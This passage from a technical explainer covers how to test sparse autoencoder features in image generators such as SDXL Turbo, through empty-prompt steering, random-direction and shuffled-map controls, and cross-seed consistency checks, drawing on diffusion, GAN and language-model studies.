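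- $\gamma$ is the strength, which the researchers set to 1 for the images they scored.

For a feature with an average activation of 3, the formula adds a vector of length 30 at every position of the grid.

Besides the other features, the intervention removes the learned offset $b_{pre}$, which is part of the SAE's reconstruction and is the same at every position in every image. It also removes the part of the real update that the SAE missed. Having the block contribute $b_{pre}$ plus the one feature would be closer to what "only this feature is active" means for the SAE.

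At $\gamma = 0$ the formula makes the block's output equal its input, so the block contributes nothing. The image generated at that setting is therefore the right baseline for isolating the feature's effect. Comparing with the ordinary empty-prompt image would mix the feature's effect with the effect of removing the block. This could matter a great deal for down.2.1, since removing that block changes the whole composition.

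### Why multiplying by k may go too far

Multiplying by $k$ restores the sum of the coefficients but not the length of the update. Suppose ten features are active at a position, each with an activation of $\mu$, and their directions are at right angles. Their combined length is

$$\sqrt{10}\,\mu \approx 3.2\,\mu$$

The replacement has length $10\mu$, about three times the length of what it replaces. If the directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.25 between each pair, the combined length is $\sqrt{10 + 90 \times 0.25}\;\mu \approx 5.7\,\mu$, and the replacement is still 1.75 times as long. The mismatch grows with $k$. When the directions are at right angles, the replacement is $\sqrt{k}$ times as long, which would be nearly 13 times for the later SAEs with $k = 160$.

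The single feature's coefficient is also ten times its average, the value that modulation with $\beta = 9$ would give at a position of average activation. The feature is active at all 256 patches, even if, like a collar feature, it normally covers only a few. The layers after the block may never have received anything similar during training, so a strange picture could be a reaction to an abnormal input.

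Testing several strengths would show how much this matters. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the coefficient equals the feature's average, and at about 0.32 the vector has the same length as the sum of the ten perpendicular features in the example. If the expected content appears at these strengths, it doesn't depend on an extreme strength.

### Results for the four blocks

For down.2.1, the composition block, the empty-prompt images often contained things related to the feature. Surkov and colleagues compared these images with the block's captions, as they had done with the top activating images:

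| Images compared with the feature's caption | Average CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| Random images | 0.12 |
| Empty-prompt images | 0.19 |
| Top activating images | 0.21 |
| Images generated from the caption | 0.25 |

The empty-prompt images fall about three quarters of the way from random images to the top activating ones. GPT-4o wrote the captions without seeing any empty-prompt images, so the match is not circular. This is good evidence that many down.2.1 features can produce roughly what their captions describe.

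For some features, though, the score is only weak evidence that the image matches the caption. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 across features, compared with 0.02 for random images. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, nearly a quarter of the features fall below 0.16, which is only two standard deviations above the random average.

The picture the model makes without intervention could also affect the scores. With the fixed seed the researchers used, the empty prompt produced something like a nature painting with a lot of green and brown. One down.2.1 feature has the caption "Indoor plants and greenery", and another is about rustic wooden surfaces, so both might score above random images even if they had no effect. Comparing each caption with the picture at $\gamma = 0$ would correct for this, and repeating the test with several seeds would show how much the starting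 noise matters.

Empty-prompt images can add to what an activation map suggests. Feature 2881 was active on the suit in the sloth picture, but its top images and its empty-prompt image suggested that it represents masked or costumed characters at a festive event. An experimenter who relied on the map alone might have named the feature "suit" and tried to change someone's clothes with it, but produced a carnival scene.

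In up.0.1, the style block, single features gave pictures that looked like textures. To check this on a larger sample, the researchers measured the CLIP similarity between each image and the word "texture":

| Images | Average similarity to "texture" |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt, up.0.1 feature | 0.20 |
| Empty prompt, up.0.0 feature | 0.18 |
| Photographs of real textures | 0.18 |
| Empty prompt, down.2.1 feature | 0.16 |
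| Empty prompt, mid.0 feature | 0.14 |
| Random images | 0.13 |

The up.0.1 images score higher than real textures, which shows a limit of the measure. A photograph of a honeycomb shows a recognizable object as well as a texture, and this may lower its similarity to the word "texture". An image with no recognizable object could score well because little else describes it.

The results for up.0.0 support this reading. Its images score as high as real textures, but the researchers found them abstract and could not relate them to the images in which the features are most active. A high texture score therefore doesn't show that a feature represents a texture. The method may also bias images towards textures, because it adds the same vector everywhere, which gives the later layers no information about where to place a single object.

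Turning on a feature in mid.0 barely changed the picture. The texture scores fit this, since they vary less for mid.0 than for any other block (a standard deviation of 0.01), as expected if the pictures are nearly identical. In that case, the empty-prompt picture without the intervention would also score roughly 0.14.

The failures in mid.0 and up.0.0 occur even though the features in these blocks are generally meaningful. The researchers took ten of each feature's top images and measured the average CLIP similarity between pairs of them. It was 0.76 for down.2.1, 0.74 for up.0.0, 0.73 for up.0.1 and 0.70 for mid.0, compared with 0.57 for random images. The up.0.0 features are therefore active in contexts almost as consistent as those for down.2.1, but turning on the features alone does not recreate those contexts.

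The other three blocks have no caption score because they have no usable captions. An image-to-image comparison would work without captions. The experimenter could measure how similar a feature's empty-prompt image is to that feature's top images, then compare this with the image's similarity to another feature's top images.

A case study of arbitrarily chosen features also made the distinction between the blocks less clear. Some down.2.1 features represented an anime or cartoon style, and one up.0.1 feature added or removed dogs' eyes.

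### What success and failure mean

A feature is sufficient for some content if turning it on is enough to produce that content, and necessary if turning it off removes the content. The empty-prompt test checks only for sufficiency. The other blocks still run and add their own content to the picture, so a success shows that the feature can produce umbrellas as the only contribution of its block, with that seed and at that strength. It doesn't show that the feature is responsible for the umbrellas in ordinary pictures.

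A feature can be sufficient to produce an object without being necessary for it. Suppose two features in a block both represent umbrellas, and the later layers draw an umbrella if either one is active. Each feature passes the empty-prompt test, but in a picture where both are active, removing one doesn't remove the umbrella.

The empty-prompt test can also miss a feature that a picture depends on. Suppose the later layers draw a button only where they receive both the button feature and evidence of cloth from an earlier block. Turning on the button feature with an empty prompt then does nothing, because there is no cloth, but removing the feature from the tuxedo picture makes the buttons disappear.

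Running both tests gives four possible results:

| | Removing the feature changes a normal picture | Removing it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The content appears on an empty prompt** | The picture depends on the feature, which can also work without a prompt | The feature can produce the content, but this picture did not depend on it |
| **The content does not appear** | The feature contributes, probably together with other features | Neither test has found a role for it |

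Even the last cell is only weak evidence that a feature has no role, since the steering strength may have been wrong or the image unsuitable. Surkov and colleagues suspect that up.0.0 features need relevant features from earlier and later blocks to have an effect. They say current vision-language models struggle to detect this kind of dependence, and they doubt that a few short sentences can describe what most features do.

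Restoring the context in stages would test their explanation. For a button feature, the experimenter could first add the feature to the block's normal update on the empty prompt, then do the same with the prompts "a man" and "a man in a plain jacket". If buttons appear only with the jacket, the feature needs clothing. If they appear with the empty prompt, it needed the rest of the block's update.

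### Doors that appear only on buildings

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), an older study of generative adversarial networks (GANs), gives the clearest evidence that context matters. A GAN turns a random vector into an image in one pass, without denoising. The study used GANs trained on single types of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. These models take no prompt, so they are unconditional in the third sense.

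The researchers worked with units, the individual channels of a layer, rather than SAE features. They first looked for units whose activation maps matched the outlines of objects. A match is only a correlation, so they then turned sets of units off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to a constant. For doors, this constant was the average activation at places where the GAN had drawn a door, whereas the empty-prompt formula uses ten times a feature's average.

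They measured the result by the average causal effect. Let $s_c(x)$ mark the pixels of image $x$ that a segmentation model assigns to class $c$. With $x_{on}$ and $x_{off}$ for the images with the units forced on and off, the effect is

$$\delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{on})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{off})]}{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and places. Dividing by the normal amount makes rare and common objects comparable. Suppose trees normally cover 10 percent of the picture, 18 percent with the units on and 2 percent with them off. The effect is then $(18 - 2)/10 = 1.6$.

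This number combines sufficiency and necessity. If trees covered 26 percent with the units on and 10 percent with them off, the effect would again be 1.6, even though turning the units off had removed no trees. Reporting sufficiency and necessity separately is better.

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they searched for sets of 20 units out of 512. Turning off such a set removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that a GAN has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what defines the scene. A simpler possibility is that more than 20 units contribute to the chairs.

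Forcing 20 door units to turn on at a single position in the fourth layer of the church model often made a door appear when that position was on a building. The door's size, orientation and material suited the wall. The intervention worked particularly well in places with windows or bricks, but it produced no door in the sky or on trees.

The researchers then followed the change through the later layers. It grew until the twelfth layer, and its effect on the last feature layer was larger near buildings than near trees and sky. So the later layers respond to the same signal differently depending on what surrounds it. The researchers left open how these layers suppress an unsuitable door.

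If Bau and colleagues had tried the door units only in the sky, they might have concluded that the units were unrelated to doors. The empty-prompt picture in SDXL Turbo was a green and brown landscape, which is a similarly poor place to test features for suit buttons and collars. Bau and colleagues also left the layer's other units active and averaged over many scenes, which gave each set of units a better chance to show an effect.

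### Features from the prompted and unprompted passes

Tinaz and colleagues tested how well features from the prompted and unprompted guidance passes in Stable Diffusion 1.4 predict object positions. Predictions from the unprompted features were less accurate in all three blocks. They suggest that these features represent more low-level visual information, while the prompt adds more meaning to the prompted features.

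The rough layout could still be read from unprompted features at the first step. That pass had received only the starting noise and the empty-string vectors, so the information must come from the noise or from general regularities, such as subjects usually being near the middle.

The SAEs also reconstructed the two passes differently. These are the shares of variance they explained with $k = 20$:

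| Block | First step, prompted | First step, unprompted | Middle step, prompted | Middle step, unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking path | 60.5% | 66.9% | 45.1% | 44.5% |
| Bottleneck | 63.3% | 72.6% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Enlarging path | 65.3% | 77.7% | 52.9% | 53.3% |

Tinaz and colleagues were surprised that the prompted activations were harder to reconstruct. A likely reason is that every image has the same text vectors in the unprompted pass, so only the noise varies at the first step and the SAE has less to represent. By the middle of the generation, both passes receive the same half-formed picture, and the gap in reconstruction has almost vanished. Because of this shared input, activations from the unprompted pass are a poor substitute for those from a true empty-prompt generation, except at the first step.

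The comparison covers only what the features predict. The researchers steered with features from the prompted pass alone, so it is unknown whether features from the unprompted pass have weaker or less specific effects.

### Models trained without conditioning

Researchers were steering unconditional diffusion models before SAEs were applied to image generation. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) edited the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck, which they named h-space. They used DDPM++, iDDPM and ADM models trained on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms or portraits from artworks. They report that directions in this space have consistent effects across images and denoising steps.

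Their method is not ordinary feature steering. As *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains, it first converts a real image into starting noise by running the sampler in reverse, then regenerates the image with shifted bottleneck activations. Each denoising step combines an estimate of the clean image with some of the predicted noise. Only the estimate uses the edited prediction $\tilde\epsilon$:

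$$z_s = \alpha_s\,\frac{z_t - \sigma_t\,\tilde\epsilon}{\alpha_t} + \sigma_s\,\epsilon$$

where $s$ is the next, less noisy time. This greatly increases the effect. Suppose $\alpha$ rises from 0.70 to 0.72 in one step while $\sigma$ falls from 0.71 to 0.69, and the edit changes the prediction by $\delta$. The latent then changes by

$$-\frac{0.72 \times 0.71}{0.70}\,\delta \approx -0.73\,\delta$$

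If the edited prediction also replaced $\epsilon$ in the last term, that term would add $0.69\,\delta$ and leave only $-0.04\,\delta$. The asymmetric rule makes the immediate effect about 18 times as large in this example. A strength from this method is therefore a poor guide to the strength needed in ordinary sampling.

*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) also works at the bottleneck, using a DDPM trained on the CelebA face photographs. The bottleneck has 8 by 8 positions with 512 numbers each, and a direction can have different values at every denoising step. Over 50 steps, a direction has more than 1.6 million numbers, so it can vary in far more ways than one SAE feature repeated across the grid.

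*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) also includes edits in unconditional models, but it does not use bottleneck directions. According to Tinaz and colleagues, it starts from the Jacobian from the model's input to its estimate of the clean image, which is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The Jacobian can show which small changes to the noisy image alter the estimate most, but these are changes to the input, not to a feature inside the network.

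The closest later work with SAEs is *CASL*, which trains them on the bottlenecks of four kinds of setting: DDPM++ for two sets of faces (FFHQ and CelebA-HQ), DDPM for LSUN churches and iDDPM for AFHQ animals. For the concept "smiling", it learns a linear map from the SAE's code $z$ to a change in the activations, guided by CLIP and text descriptions. It then selects the feature with the largest weight. With one feature $i$, the edit is

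$$\Delta h = \alpha\, z_i\, \mathbf{w}_i$$

This resembles modulation, except that $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a column of the learned map and not the feature direction from the SAE's decoder. A successful edit shows that $\mathbf{w}_i$ can produce a smile, but it doesn't show that the SAE's decoder direction would.

*CASL* evaluates an edit by dividing the change in a classifier's score for the target attribute by the average change for other attributes. On 32 face images, the ratio was 4.5 for smiling, compared with 3.4 for the best other method. For "big nose" it was 1.06 against 1.04, no real difference given standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8. The ratio uses absolute changes, so an edit that removed smiles could do as well as one that added them, though the example pictures show the intended direction.

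Smile edits were most precise with one feature, and adding more made them less precise. But a classifier recognized smiles better with more features. It was right 67 percent of the time with only the top feature and 99 percent of the time with the top 16. The best single feature for an edit therefore carries only part of the information about the concept.

Ijishakin et al. (2024), in *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, similarly report that changing one SAE unit at a single denoising step can meaningfully change the output. Like the other bottleneck studies, theirs modifies existing activations. The empty-prompt test replaces a layer's whole contribution with one feature, which none of this work does.

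A face model would be a useful place to try this because it needs no prompt and still provides a reliable context. A smile feature would always have a face to act on, as long as the rest of the network could still draw one. If the feature failed, missing context would be a less likely explanation than it is in SDXL Turbo. However, a success would be little evidence about whether the same kind of feature works without a face.

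## Checking that the effect comes from the feature

Steering adds a direction at the positions where a feature is active. If the image then changes at those positions, that direction may be the cause, or any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect. Control runs that disturb the network equally without using the feature are needed to tell these apart.

### The placement problem

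Modulation is applied only where the feature is active. If the later layers mostly keep a disturbance near where it entered, almost any direction will change that area most. Xie and Kitahara added meaningless random vectors to FLUX.1, and these also had their strongest effect close to the edited positions.

The locality table therefore doesn't show whether the style block's ratio of 4.7 is due to the learned directions. If random directions on the same maps gave a ratio of 4.5, the locality would come from the block and the placement, and the learned directions would add almost nothing. If random directions gave only 1.5, the learned directions would be unusually local.

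### The controls

All the runs have the same form:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, T_{ij}\, \mathbf{g}$$

where $T$ is a map and $\mathbf{g}$ a direction of length one. The feature's own run uses its activation map and its feature direction. Each control changes one of these and keeps the rest.

The simplest control is a random direction of equal norm on the same map. The experimenter draws 1,280 numbers from a normal distribution, scales the vector to length one and uses it as $\mathbf{g}$, so the edit has the same length as the feature's at every position. If the random edit changes the picture as much and in the same way as the feature does, size and placement explain the effect. If the feature makes cloth striped while random directions only smudge it, the stripes come from the feature's direction. One random draw is too few. With 19 draws, a feature that is no better than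 a random direction has a 5 percent chance of getting the best of the 20 scores.

Random directions are a lenient control, though. In 1,280 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a dot product of about 0.03 with any given feature direction, so it barely changes anything the later layers respond to. It may also point in a direction along which real activations hardly vary. Random vectors with the same covariance as the block's real updates would be a stricter control.

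Adding the direction of another real feature on the same map is usually an even stricter test. For example, the experimenter could add the direction of a fur feature wherever the stripe feature is active. If fur appears there, with a similar ratio of inside to outside change, then the stripes are specific to the stripe feature, but the locality of the change is not. If several unrelated features all produce stripes, then adding any meaningful direction would probably have made the image striped. The substitute direction should have a small dot product with the stripe direction, because otherwise the control would also add part of the stripe direction.

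To test whether placement matters, shuffling the map keeps the direction and the activation values but assigns the values to different positions. If stripes appear wherever the direction is added, the direction carries the content and the map only determines where it goes. If they appear only at the original positions, the effect depends on something that was already there. A full shuffle breaks one compact region into isolated patches, which could weaken the effect by itself. Shifting the whole map sideways keeps its shape and is often the better choice. The inside change should then be measured at the new positions.

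Exact ablation, with $\beta = -1$, tests whether the original picture depended on the feature, and its strength is fixed. The control subtracts a random vector of the same length at each position. If removing the feature thins out the stripes and subtracting the random vector doesn't, the picture depended on the feature. If neither visibly changes the picture, the edit may have been too small, since $\beta = -1$ adds a vector only a fifth as long as $\beta = 5$ does.

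Equal norms don't guarantee equal changes in the image. If a control changes the image much less than the feature does, a second run should increase the control's strength until both produce the same amount of change inside the region. Otherwise, the feature might produce more stripes only because it changes the image more overall.

Finally, these checks need to be repeated with different prompts and starting noise. Ten prompts with five noise seeds each give 50 pairs of images, but images from the same prompt resemble each other, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of prompts. A claim about the features of a whole block also requires testing many of them.

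### What the diffusion studies ran

Neither Surkov and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues appear to have used a random direction of equal norm or a shuffled map as a control. Surkov and colleagues did compare how similar the top-activating images were for SAE features and for other directions. For down.2.1, the average pairwise similarity was 0.76 for features, 0.65 for neurons and 0.58 for principal components, but this doesn't measure the effects of steering. Their editing benchmark does compare the effects of features with those of neurons and dense steering, but without matching the size of the edits.

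The steering benchmark of Xu and colleagues comes close to the second control. Direct and contrastive retrieval often select different features for the same mask, and contrastive retrieval produces higher gains, which shows that the choice of direction matters. But both methods are designed to find a relevant feature, so the benchmark doesn't measure the gain from an irrelevant feature or a random direction. That gain would probably also be above zero, because the benchmark keeps the best result from ten steering strengths.

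Their style experiment does include a wrong feature as a control. They suppressed ten styles, such as mosaic and Van Gogh, using eight subjects and five seeds for each, and used a classifier to check whether the style was still there. When they suppressed the right feature, the classifier did not detect the style in 53.8 percent of images on SANA-Sprint and 44.0 percent on Nitro. When they suppressed a feature chosen for one of the other styles, those rates were 3.5 and 1.2 percent.

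The wrong feature may have done almost nothing. The classifier missed each style as often in the unmodified images as in those edited with the wrong feature, at overall rates of 3.5 percent for SANA-Sprint and about 1.2 percent for Nitro. This is probably because the wrong feature keeps its own activation map and threshold. A mosaic feature, for example, is probably rarely active enough in a Van Gogh picture to trigger the edit. The control shows that the procedure doesn't damage styles indiscriminately, but not that an equally large edit in another direction would have left the style intact.

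In some of the other dictionaries, the wrong features had large effects:

| Generator and dictionary | Right feature | Wrong feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, TopK, no centring | 53.8% | 3.5% | 50.3 |
| SANA-Sprint, L1, no centring | 89.0% | 49.5% | 39.5 |
| Nitro, JumpReLU, mean-centred | 44.0% | 1.2% | 42.8 |
| Nitro, JumpReLU, LayerNorm | 86.0% | 50.7% | 35.3 |

Without the control, the second and fourth dictionaries would look far better than the others, but more than half of their apparent success also occurs with the wrong feature. Xu and colleagues chose the first and third as their main results, using the same images they report, because these suppressed the most while keeping other styles and objects at least 90 percent recognizable. Suppression also varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. On SANA-Sprint, the chosen dictionary suppressed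 mosaic in every image and neon lines in 2.5 percent, while on Nitro the figures were 32.5 percent for mosaic and 90 percent for neon lines.

### When activation and effect come apart

The best evidence that a feature's activations are a poor guide to its effects comes from language models. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. Both rely on the 20 words or word fragments that the feature direction most promotes when projected straight onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked token from the list. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

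$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200. Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network and high output scores of the last third. One layer-8 feature is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and it steered the text towards hair as expected.

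The researchers then counted how many listed tokens appeared in texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Keeping random subsets of the same size gave no significant improvement. This test is partly circular, because the same word list is used both to compute the output score and to measure success. On AxBench, a separate steering benchmark that avoids this problem, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These gains are smaller than the two- to threefold improvement reported in the paper, which seems to be relative to the lower SAE scores that AxBench had published (0.191 and 0.140).

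Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why no score based only on observed activations can determine the effect of adding a feature's direction. Suppose all observed activations have the form $(x, 0)$ and the output always equals $x$. The functions $x$ and $x + 100y$ fit these data equally well, but adding the direction $(0, 1)$ leaves the first unchanged and increases the second by 100. In the groups of prompts that Guo, Li and Chen evaluated, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the span of the observed variation.

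Their alternative uses the model's gradient. If an intervention changes the activations $H$ by $\Delta(H)$, and $F$ is the output of interest, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

This takes one backward pass per prompt. The researchers tested it on four pairs of language models and SAEs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, using 1,755 evaluation prompts. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A linear regression of the output on the feature's activation was right in only 17 to 35 percent. The regression did worse than guessing, probably in part because it used only the last position in the prompt. If a feature is inactive there, the regression predicts no change, which is wrong for every ablation that had an effect.

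One of their examples also shows why equal norm matters but isn't enough. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing a discovery method's top-ranked feature barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit had only a quarter of the norm. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

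The gradient method could work for image models with a differentiable score such as CLIP similarity. It would take little compute to shortlist features this way before running full generations. But the method gives only a first-order estimate, which is unreliable at large strengths like $\beta = 10$.

### Consistency across contexts

An average effect can hide differences between prompts. If a feature adds stripes to shirts and removes them from curtains, its average effect on stripes could be zero.

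In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts in the language model Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. To keep the SAE's reconstruction error out of the comparison, they subtracted the scores under the full reconstruction from the scores under the reconstruction without the feature. They used three SAEs, each trained at layer 12 with about 65,000 features.

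In all three, effects rarely stayed along a single direction. The paper distinguishes features tied to stored facts, such as the country a city is in, from features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing a fact feature more often had structured effects, though these usually spanned several directions. Removing an operation feature mostly had scattered effects, which makes sense if the word to copy differs each time. But the copying task yielded only four or five operation features per SAE, while between 1,167 and 7,715 fact features were active in enough contexts to analyse.

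Image features could have the same problem. A feature that means "repeat the neighbouring texture" would produce brick in one picture and fur in another, so an experimenter who scored it against one caption would miss its consistent role.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a measure of consistency that would transfer easily to images. With $e_i$ for the effect in context $i$ and $\bar e$ for the average effect over $n$ contexts, the signed stability is

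$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(e_i, \bar e)$$

An absolute version ignores the signs of the cosines. Suppose two contexts have the effect $(1, 0)$ and a third has $(-1, 0)$. The signed stability is $(1 + 1 - 1)/3 = 0.33$, but the absolute stability is 1. The signed version is safer for a causal claim, because a feature that has the opposite effect in a third of pictures does not match its label. For images, $e_i$ could be the difference between the CLIP embeddings of the steered and original pictures.

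### Predicting side effects

Duan also tried to predict, before any steering, which features would have clean effects. The study covers 300 features in each of four language models (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B). It measures stability and collateral spread, which is the number of later features that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. The predictors are statistics that take little compute, including how crowded the dictionary is around the feature direction, which features are active together, and how broadly the direction affects the output scores.

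Together these predicted clean steering better than a feature's frequency or typical activation did. Duan then ranked unseen features by predicted cleanness and compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features on new texts. In GPT-2-small, the top features were more stable and had less collateral spread. In Pythia-70M, only the gain in stability was clear. In Llama-3.1-8B, the benefit was less collateral spread. Gemma-2-2B showed the same benefit, but only partially. The most useful predictor also differed between models.

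Some of the variation between models could come from steering strength, because the study adds the direction at a strength of 1 in every model even though activation norms differ. The study also uses the absolute version of stability to determine what counts as clean, so its screening could favour features whose effects reverse. The crowding statistic would be easy to try on image models because it requires only the decoder matrix, but it is unknown whether it predicts change outside the activation region.

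### Another SAE, trained from another seed

Retraining an SAE from a different random seed gives a different dictionary. If a feature belongs to the model being studied, the second dictionary should contain a counterpart with the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two encoders that analyse images but don't generate them.

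The test has three settings, which differ in the encoder, the layer or the size of the dictionary. Each has five SAEs that differ only in their seed. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and paired each with its match in the other four, choosing the matches so that the directions agreed as closely as possible overall. This gives 2,560 pairs per setting. After ablating a feature and, separately, its match, Li compared the resulting changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the encoder's output:

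$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.25. If the two changes are equally large, their cosine must be at least 0.875.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 | 70% |

None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among real features. These controls are much closer to what diffusion studies need than anything in the locality test.

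In another check, similar to the shuffled map, Li copied each SAE and kept every direction, but moved the encoder's detectors to different features, so that each direction used another feature's activations. None of the 640 pairs passed, even though the directions in each pair were identical. An ablation therefore needs the right activations as well as the right direction.

This is why comparing directions isn't enough to match features between SAEs. Li found a better prediction by comparing what the two features add at the layer itself:

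$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the activations over all image positions, and $r$ the ratio of their sizes. With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.90$ and $r = 1$, the result is 0.29, which exceeds the limit of 0.25 even though both cosines are high. This rule was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the SAEs' encoder and decoder directions. It can still fail because later layers may treat similar inputs differently. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, on images not used to select it.

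Most failures don't seem to come from the second SAE splitting one feature into several. Combinations of up to eight features passed only slightly more often than single matches, for example 1,795 times versus 1,790 in the last setting. A feature that fails can still have a real effect on the output, but we can't claim that its exact effect is independent of the training run. Pass rates may be quite different for SAEs in diffusion models.

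### A worked checklist

Suppose an experimenter suspects that a feature in SDXL Turbo's style block puts stripes on cloth. They generate images for 20 prompts that mention clothing, using five seeds per prompt. A judge decides whether the stripes changed as predicted, without knowing which run each image came from. For the shifted map, the judge looks at the new positions. The numbers here are invented.

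| Run | Inside change | Outside change | Ratio | Stripes changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on its own map, $\beta = 5$ | 70 | 20 | 3.5 | 76 of 100 |
| Random directions, same map (average of 19) | 45 | 14 | 3.2 | 5 of 100 |
| Other features, same map (average of 10) | 64 | 20 | 3.2 | 8 of 100 |
| Feature on a shifted map | 60 | 19 | 3.2 | 30 of 100 |
| Feature removed, $\beta = -1$ | 12 | 4 | 3.0 | 41 of 100 |
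| Random subtraction of the same size | 8 | 3 | 2.7 | 4 of 100 |

1. Compare the ratios first. The feature's 3.5 is hardly above the 3.2 for random directions, so placement explains most of the locality.
2. Compare the content. Only the feature reliably produces stripes. Since random directions changed the picture less, raise their strength until the inside change is also 70. If they then produce stripes in 7 images, the size of the disturbance is not the explanation.
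3. Check where the shifted map landed. Suppose it covered cloth in 35 images and produced stripes in 28 of them, but in only 2 of the other 65. The direction can then put stripes in new places, provided there is cloth.
4. Compare the removal with its own control. Stripes faded in 41 images when the feature was gone and in 4 after the random subtraction, so a good part of the original pictures depended on the feature.
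5. Break the results down by prompt. If 15 prompts account for 75 of the 76 successes, the feature works on 15 prompts out of 20, and the other five need a look. Perhaps they all show leather.
6. Calculate the signed stability over the prompts. A value of 0.7 for the 15 successful prompts and 0.1 for the others would support treating them as different cases.
7. Train a second SAE from another seed and find the match. With a direction cosine of 0.93, an activation cosine of 0.85 and equal sizes, the error at the layer is $2 - 2 \times 0.93 \times 0.85 = 0.42$, well above 0.25. The experimenter can still report that this direction puts stripes on cloth, but shouldn't expect another dictionary to contain the same feature.
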